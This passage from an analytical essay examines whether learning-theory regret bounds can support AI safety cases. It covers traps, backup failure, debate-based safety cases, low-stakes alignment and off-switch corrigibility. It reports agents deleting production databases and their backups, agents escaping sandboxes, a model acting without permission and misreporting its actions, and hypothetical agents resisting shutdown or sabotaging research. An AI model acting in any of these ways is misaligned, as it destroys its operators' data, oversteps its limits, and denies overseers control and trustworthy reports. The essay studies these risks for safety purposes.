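Kaya and colleagues observe that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS cases, the data survived in "a layer the agent could not reach". That layer isn't a law of nature like locality. Engineers built it, companies pay for it, and it can fail. A simple way to include it in the hazard rate is to write

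$$h = m \times f,$$

where m is the rate of serious mistakes and f is the fraction that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent deletes a database once a year and the backups fail 5% of the time. It then destroys a database permanently about once every 20 years. If half of its mistakes delete the backups as well, that becomes about once every two years, even though it makes no more mistakes than before.

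This is a realistic worry, because the agents at DataTalks.Club and PocketOS deleted the backups their owners were counting on. Companies that had further copies rescued those owners, but others may not be so lucky. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a customer of PocketOS's hosting provider asked for the same kind of rescue after deleting data inside a database, and was told that these were "two very different scenarios".

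Institutions can also improve after an accident. Railway, the provider that restored PocketOS's data, used to carry out such deletions immediately. According to Tom's Hardware, it now delays them by 48 hours. This turns a possible trap into a minor inconvenience for anyone who notices in time. Such improvements are a good argument for the optimistic side, provided people can survive the first accident.

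The people who do the repairs can also be overwhelmed. At the rate in Telrandhe and Sharma's experiment, one helper could keep up with about ten robot arms at most. More generally, suppose that one team repairs one kind of damage, that each repair takes s days of work on average, and that λ incidents arrive per day at random. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from damage to repair is

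$$R = \frac{s}{1 - \lambda s}.$$

| Incidents per day, if each repair takes one day | Average time until repaired |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 days |
| 0.5 | 2 days |
| 0.9 | 10 days |
| 0.99 | 100 days |
| 1 or more | The backlog keeps growing |

When incidents rise from 0.5 to 0.99 a day, the number of mistakes roughly doubles but each one takes 50 times as long to fix, so the total loss rises about a hundredfold. Each mistake is as repairable as before, yet an ordinary loss has become a quasi-trap. Measurements of recovery made when agents are few may therefore be misleading once millions are at work, especially if one fault makes many of them fail together.

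More capable agents could help with repairs, which would lower s and might more than offset the extra damage. But if the repairing agents share the faults of the agents that caused the damage, they may fail when people need them most.

The main disagreement about whether the world is close enough to a recoverable one is over whether f will stay low, and both sides could accept all of the evidence above. Optimists can point to the long record of hospitals, engineers and backup systems limiting the damage from mistakes. Their opponents can reply that this record depends on those institutions staying independent of the agents and having spare capacity.

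### What would settle it

The most useful data would be recovery times and failure rates for each kind of damage. Every record should include who did the repair, how much they recovered, how long it took and how busy they were. The data should also include mistakes that people fixed easily, since public reports mostly leave those out. *The Agent Incident Registry* could be a starting point, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from known failures without also measuring how much agents are used.

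People would also have to agree on what counts as reversible, which is difficult. When a reviewer using AI assistance rated 148 of the tools in Waghmare and Sufi's collection, only 75 of the ratings matched those in the existing draft.

For data and equipment, operators can damage a copy on purpose and see whether their staff can restore it, rather than wait for accidents. By the 3/n rule, 300 independent drills without a failure would show with 95% confidence that f is below about 1% under the conditions tested. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the owner of DataTalks.Club introduced regular tests of this kind after his accident. Kaya and colleagues ran their drills within ten minutes of each mistake. Some drills should also start days after the damage, when other people have made further changes, and some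 should involve many failures at once.

To study changes in beliefs, researchers could follow regular users of persuasive systems for several years and have judges who never talked to those systems assess the results. Drills are of little use for deaths or for leaked secrets that nobody can replace. Almost none of these mistakes can be undone, so f is already close to 1 and the hazard rate is roughly the rate at which agents make them.

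## What this means for safety arguments based on learning theory

Regret theorems matter outside learning theory mainly because somebody might use one to argue that an agent is safe. The argument would form part of a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. It would go roughly like this:

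1. The world in which the agent will run belongs to a class C.
2. Algorithm X has low regret in every world in C.
3. An agent with low regret doesn't cause the harm in question.
4. The deployed system behaves like X.
5. Therefore the deployed system won't cause the harm.

Traps make it hard to find a class C that contains the real world and on which some algorithm has low regret. If C is the class of communicating MDPs, UCRL2 has low regret over long enough runs, but a world with a reachable staircase isn't in C. If C is wide enough to include both versions of Heaven or Hell, a real deployment is much more likely to be in C, but no algorithm has low regret on C.

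An operator can compromise by accepting a small chance q of falling into a trap, which adds at most qT to the expected regret, or by restricting C to worlds with a trustworthy mentor. Someone then has to measure q or check that the mentor is trustworthy, because no theorem can establish either.

### What low regret rules out

Suppose the ambulance scheduler's model of the city is communicating, so the usual theorems apply. Suppose also that the designers subtract a penalty M from the reward for each avoidable death, and that everything else earns between 0 and 1 per step. If M is large enough, it seems that low regret would require almost no avoidable deaths.

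It doesn't, because the usual bounds grow with the range of the rewards. If the bound is B(T) for rewards between 0 and 1, it becomes (M + 1)B(T) once the penalty is included. The scheduler can gain at most T in ordinary reward by letting people die. So if N is the expected number of avoidable deaths,

$$MN - T \;\le\; \text{Regret} \;\le\; (M+1)\,B(T), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad N \;\le\; \left(1+\tfrac{1}{M}\right)B(T) + \tfrac{T}{M}.$$

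As M grows, this limit on N falls towards B(T) but never below it. In the earlier example of a world with 10 states, 10 actions and a diameter of 100, B(T) is on the order of 100,000 over a million decisions. The theorem is then consistent with that many avoidable deaths, however heavily the designers penalise each one. A real scheduler might cause none, but the regret bound gives no reason to expect that.

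A theorem that limits the harm directly, as the mentor-based result from Plaut and colleagues does for catastrophes, gives a better reason.

### Whether the deployed system is the one in the theorem

Current language-model agents don't run UCRL2, delegative reinforcement learning or any other algorithm with a proven regret bound. Developers train a neural network to predict text, adjust it with reinforcement learning, and usually leave its weights fixed between releases. Kosoy believes that deep reinforcement learning satisfies regret bounds relative to some natural prior, but that nobody yet knows how to describe that prior or how fast the regret shrinks. She mentions a result on three-layer networks as a lead. Until someone finds the prior, nobody can check whether it gives enough weight to worlds with the traps that matter.

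Developers can instead test whether a system behaves well, but they may miss some failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw new kinds of failure that pre-deployment evaluations had not captured, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and monitoring.

The theorems also assume that an agent affects the world only through its chosen actions. A program that breaks out of its own server violates this assumption, so a bound on its official outputs doesn't cover what it does next. Kosoy suggested closing this gap with homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it. She acknowledged that the extra computation might make such a system uncompetitive.

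### Regret bounds as alignment guarantees

If all these gaps were closed, a low bound on regret would, to some extent, guarantee alignment, provided the reward correctly expresses what people want. Kosoy's programme rests on the observation that, with such a reward, regret measures how far the agent falls short of what people want.

This would be trivial if people first had to write down the correct reward. But in Kosoy's protocols, the agent may never see that reward and has to infer it, for example from a mentor's actions. The theorem still bounds the agent's regret as measured by the true reward.

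She wants proofs because people may get only one attempt at building a very capable system, and because without a theory it is hard to know how far evidence from weaker systems applies to more capable ones. She still expects some quantities in the risk analysis, such as facts about human behaviour, to come from measurement, with cautious margins for error.

Her "Hippocratic principle", an example of what she would like to prove, requires that an AI assistant not make failure more likely than if the person worked alone. Suppose a programmer who judges such risks well reports a 99% chance of getting through the next hour without a disaster. The assistant draws five plans from its model of what the programmer might do and carries out the one it expects the programmer to rate best. The programmer's own risk is at most 1%, so the assistant's risk is at most 5%, provided its model is accurate.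 The assistant acts in the programmer's place only if it can show that the likely gain outweighs the added risk.

Over an eight-hour day, a 5% hourly risk adds up to 34%, compared with about 8% for the programmer alone. The assistant would need either a very large advantage to justify that risk or a much safer programmer to imitate.

### Byrnes and the off-switch

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long commentary on Kosoy's work, is suspicious of how much these arguments seem to prove. His example is corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. Many alignment researchers expect this to be difficult, because an agent can pursue almost any goal better if nobody switches it off. Yet corrigibility seems to follow easily from a regret bound. Seizing the off-switch would score badly on the objective, and the bound guarantees that the agent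 scores well, so the agent won't seize the switch.

Byrnes can't identify a particular flaw in this argument, but he suspects that it moves the hard part of the problem into proving the regret bound. Suppose that some type of AI system revises its concepts as it learns, until its goals no longer refer to what its designers meant, and that only a special component prevents this. Systems without the component will perform badly, so nobody can prove a good bound for that type of system in general. A valid proof would have to include the component and the problem it solves. Published regret proofs look like ordinary statistics and include neither.

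As Byrnes understands her, Kosoy would answer that she doesn't need to know what an algorithm is trying to do, because the bound covers what it outputs. He replies that if an algorithm can develop goals of its own, nobody will be able to prove the bound without dealing with those goals.

Byrnes also doubts that the algorithms she can analyse will become capable enough. A program that updates probabilities on a list of hypotheses isn't trying to do anything, so it may be safe. But to predict how a researcher's new idea will turn out, an assistant has to think of the idea first. Byrnes thinks this requires a system that learns by reinforcement which thoughts are worth having, and such a system might seek control of its off-switch so that it can keep thinking.

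Kosoy makes a strong claim in the other direction, that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must have regret that vanishes in the limit relative to some natural prior. If she is right, her theory covers the systems Byrnes worries about. But vanishing regret in the limit doesn't show what a system will do in its first year, and Byrnes's question about the proof remains open.

The off-switch argument has a flaw when its regret bound assumes a communicating world. If an agent that seizes the switch can keep people from ever regaining control, the seizure is a trap and the world isn't communicating. The theorem then guarantees nothing about the agent's score, so seizing the switch doesn't contradict it. The argument works only with a bound that allows for this trap.

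Kosoy has proposed a further guarantee that might help, because it doesn't depend on the agent modelling its user accurately. For any event S that the agent can observe, compare two policies. One follows the baseline until S happens, and the other follows the agent's learning algorithm until S happens. Both then switch to whatever is best by the user's own beliefs. She defines the agent's "dangerousness" as

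$$\mathbb{E}\left[U(\pi_{\text{base}\to S})\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[U(\pi_{\text{learn}\to S})\right],$$

where U is utility. The switch at S makes lost opportunities count. An agent that does no immediate damage but ruins something a better successor could have used scores as dangerous.

Suppose the user tries to shut the agent down, and the baseline is to comply. Injuring the user to prevent the shutdown would lose value permanently, and resisting harmlessly for a long time would lose value in the meantime. An agent with low dangerousness could therefore resist only briefly and harmlessly before complying.

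Kosoy isn't sure that anyone can achieve this for every S. An agent can learn how a user answers a question, but it can't be certain that the user would stick to that answer after hearing a rebuttal.

### Low-stakes alignment

In *Low stakes alignment*, Christiano (2021) instead excludes the worst errors from the problem. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only average behaviour over long periods matters. Developers can then keep collecting data and retraining the system, so its behaviour changes before anything irreversibly bad happens.

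To make this precise, let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves well from then on. Let y_t be its actual output and y*_t the output of a well-behaved system. Producing y_t and behaving well afterwards is the same as reaching the next step and producing y*_{t+1} there, so U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) equals U_t(y_t). The total regret therefore splits into one term per step:

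$$U_0(y^*_0) - U_T(y_T) \;=\; \sum_{t=0}^{T} \left[\,U_t(y^*_t) - U_t(y_t)\,\right].$$

This turns a long planning problem into many one-step problems. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change the expected utility, and let k be the number of steps before the system can learn from new data. Christiano's goal is to keep total regret within a constant times

$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T}.$$

Stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, achieves this kind of bound when the loss function is convex, meaning bowl-shaped. Neural networks' loss functions aren't convex, and Christiano accepts that he can't easily prove the bound for them. He still expects something similar to hold, because a training method that has difficulty finding good solutions limits both misaligned and aligned models.

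ρ limits the loss from one mistake, as the diameter D does in the UCRL2 bound. In a world with traps, ρ can be nearly everything at stake. A commenter on Christiano's post restates the condition as one where traps can't happen in a small set of actions.

In the delivery robot's corridor, the worst single mistake is a step in the wrong direction. It wastes two steps, worth 0.1 parcels at the best average rate. If the robot retrains every 100 steps, then over a million steps

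$$\rho k \sqrt{T} = 0.1 \times 100 \times 1{,}000 = 10{,}000 \text{ parcels},$$

or 20% of the 50,000 it could deliver (leaving out constants). If the side door leads to the staircase, a single action early in the run can lose almost all 50,000 parcels. The same formula then gives 5 billion, which rules nothing out.

Low stakes alone don't make a world safe. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. If people there can't understand what their AI systems are doing, the situation could still deteriorate through steps that each look unimportant. Retraining helps only if the training objective penalizes that deterioration.

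### A safety case based on debate

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) builds Christiano's condition into a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The concern is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false results. In debate training, two AI systems argue about an answer, a human or a model of a human judges the argument, and the winner is rewarded. The designers hope this makes honesty the best strategy.

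The safety argument depends on four claims: (1) training has taught the system to play the debate game well, (2) a system that plays well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases, (3) continued training during deployment keeps that fraction below some ε, and (4) errors at that rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues put the agent in an offline datacentre. Researchers send it a question, it works for perhaps 12 hours, and it returns something like a research paper. The researchers then reset the datacentre. Because nobody can tell where the judges will fail, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is the worst possible one. The key quantity is then Z, the smallest number of bad actions that could together cause an unacceptable outcome.

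Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run and at most 0.1% of them, or ten, are bad. That is tolerable if it takes 50 bad actions to cause irreversible harm. If a single bad action can cause it, even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 is too high.

The reset can undo what happens inside the datacentre, but it can't undo the paper's release or its effect on people who have read it. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose holding extra debates about the paper and using it only if it passes all of them. If each debate had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous falsehood, independently of the others, all five debates would miss it once in 100,000 cases. But the debates all rely on versions of the same model, so they may well miss the same falsehoods.

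Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that when a single error is unacceptable, developers can't rely on training during deployment to correct the system, because the correction comes after the harm. Developers would instead need evidence that the system isn't behaving well in training only to behave differently later, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be much harder to provide. Even when the stakes are low, they don't think anyone can make a strong case yet. Among other things, developers lack a way to show that the system isn't deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reward.

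### What AISI and OpenAI ask for

UK AISI's research agenda *Learning Theory* acknowledges that continued training gives only an average-case regret bound, so individual errors could still occur. It lists several open problems about preventing such errors or limiting their damage.

One question is whether developers could apply similar techniques to candidate actions before the system carries them out. For example, the robot's designers might hold a debate about whether it should open the side door before it does so. That is the right time to look for a trap, but the debaters need some evidence about what is behind the door.

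UK AISI also asks whether a system could decline unsafe or uncertain requests while keeping regret bounded, how to restrict what it can do in the remaining error cases, and whether theory can bound the largest harm its mistakes could cause. The agenda therefore covers irreversible error, as open questions for researchers. UK AISI also asks for guarantees that apply to systems people can run in practice, which would address the gap between the algorithm in the theorem and the one in use.

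In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026), OpenAI makes the more immediate proposal that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company treats full safety cases as a long-term aim and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

The documentation would cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, someone from another team would write a dissenting report, and any senior leader reviewing the case could veto the run. Training would pause automatically if nobody answered a priority alert in time. OpenAI would also have a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security hole, undermined the case.

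An automatic pause reduces k, the number of decisions a system makes before someone can correct it, but it can't undo damage done before the pause. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* doesn't mention a stricter standard for irreparable damage. It also reports that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI described its safeguards for those stages in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. None of these controls depends on a regret theorem.

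### A coding agent and a payments agent

In one hypothetical deployment, a company gives a coding agent a copy of its software on a virtual machine without internet access, and restores the machine from a snapshot every evening. A programmer reviews the day's code before anyone uses it. In another, a small firm lets an agent pay invoices and answer customers' emails.

| Premise | Coding agent | Payments and email agent |
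|---|---|---|
| The world belongs to C | Nearly, while the sandbox holds | Roughly for small payments, but not for email |
| Some algorithm has low regret on C | Proven for small models with resets, but not for real software projects | Proven only under strong conditions, such as a reliable mentor |
| Low regret excludes the harm | Yes for wasted work, no for flaws the reward misses | No for leaks or for harm to outsiders |
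| The deployed system behaves like the algorithm | Nobody has shown this | Nobody has shown this |

If someone proved that the coding agent's total regret over 1,000 working days is at most 50 days of output, the company could plan on losing no more than 50 days of work. It would still need the review, because the nightly reset doesn't affect code that has left the sandbox.

Even without the theorem, the worst an agent that stays inside the sandbox can do is waste all 1,000 days. The snapshot limits the damage, and the regret bound only helps the company predict how useful the agent will be. This kind of guarantee is therefore easiest to justify in settings like the sandbox, where safety hardly depends on it.

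The company needs other evidence about how agents could escape the sandbox. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone, and it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape. If one run in 100,000 ended in an escape, a company with 1,000 agents, each running once a day, would see about ten escapes in 1,000 days. By the 3/n rule, the company would need 300,000 trial runs without an escape to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 100,000. It should also plant known security flaws in some of the code and count how many its reviewers catch.

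The firm can make payments low-stakes itself. Suppose it caps each payment at €200, and a bookkeeper checks the day's 50 payments every evening. If the bookkeeper catches any fraud and stops the agent, the firm loses at most €10,000, even if it recovers none of the money. Here the cap and the bookkeeper protect the firm far better than Christiano's theorem would. With ρ at €200 and k at 50, his formula limits the loss to about €1.1 million over a year of 12,500 payments, which total at most €2.5 million.

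The firm has no equivalent cap for email. A single message with the customer list attached could cost more than all the payments combined. Customers would bear part of that loss, and the firm's reward may not include their part.

An employee already does this job, so a mentor-based theorem suits it best. If the theorem's conditions held, the firm could expect the agent to do nearly as well as the employee in the long run. But the firm couldn't conclude that ruin is unlikely, because an agent can meet a reasonable regret condition and still have an 18% chance of falling into a trap.

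Such a theorem also requires an agent that asks when it should. OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model partly because the model continued with tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal article that thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model also wasn't always honest about what it had done, so its account of when it asked would be poor evidence.

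The firm could test the agent on a copy of its inbox, with fake invoices and requests for confidential data mixed in. In live use, it could hold every message with an attachment or a new recipient for an hour so staff can review it, and plant some bad messages to see how many they stop. If the agent sends 25,000 emails a year, the staff stop 90% of the bad ones, and the firm will accept one leak in ten years, then the agent may attempt a leak at most once in 25,000 emails. To show that with 95% confidence, the firm would need 75,000 test emails with no attempted leaks, and it would have to repeat the test whenever it changes the model.
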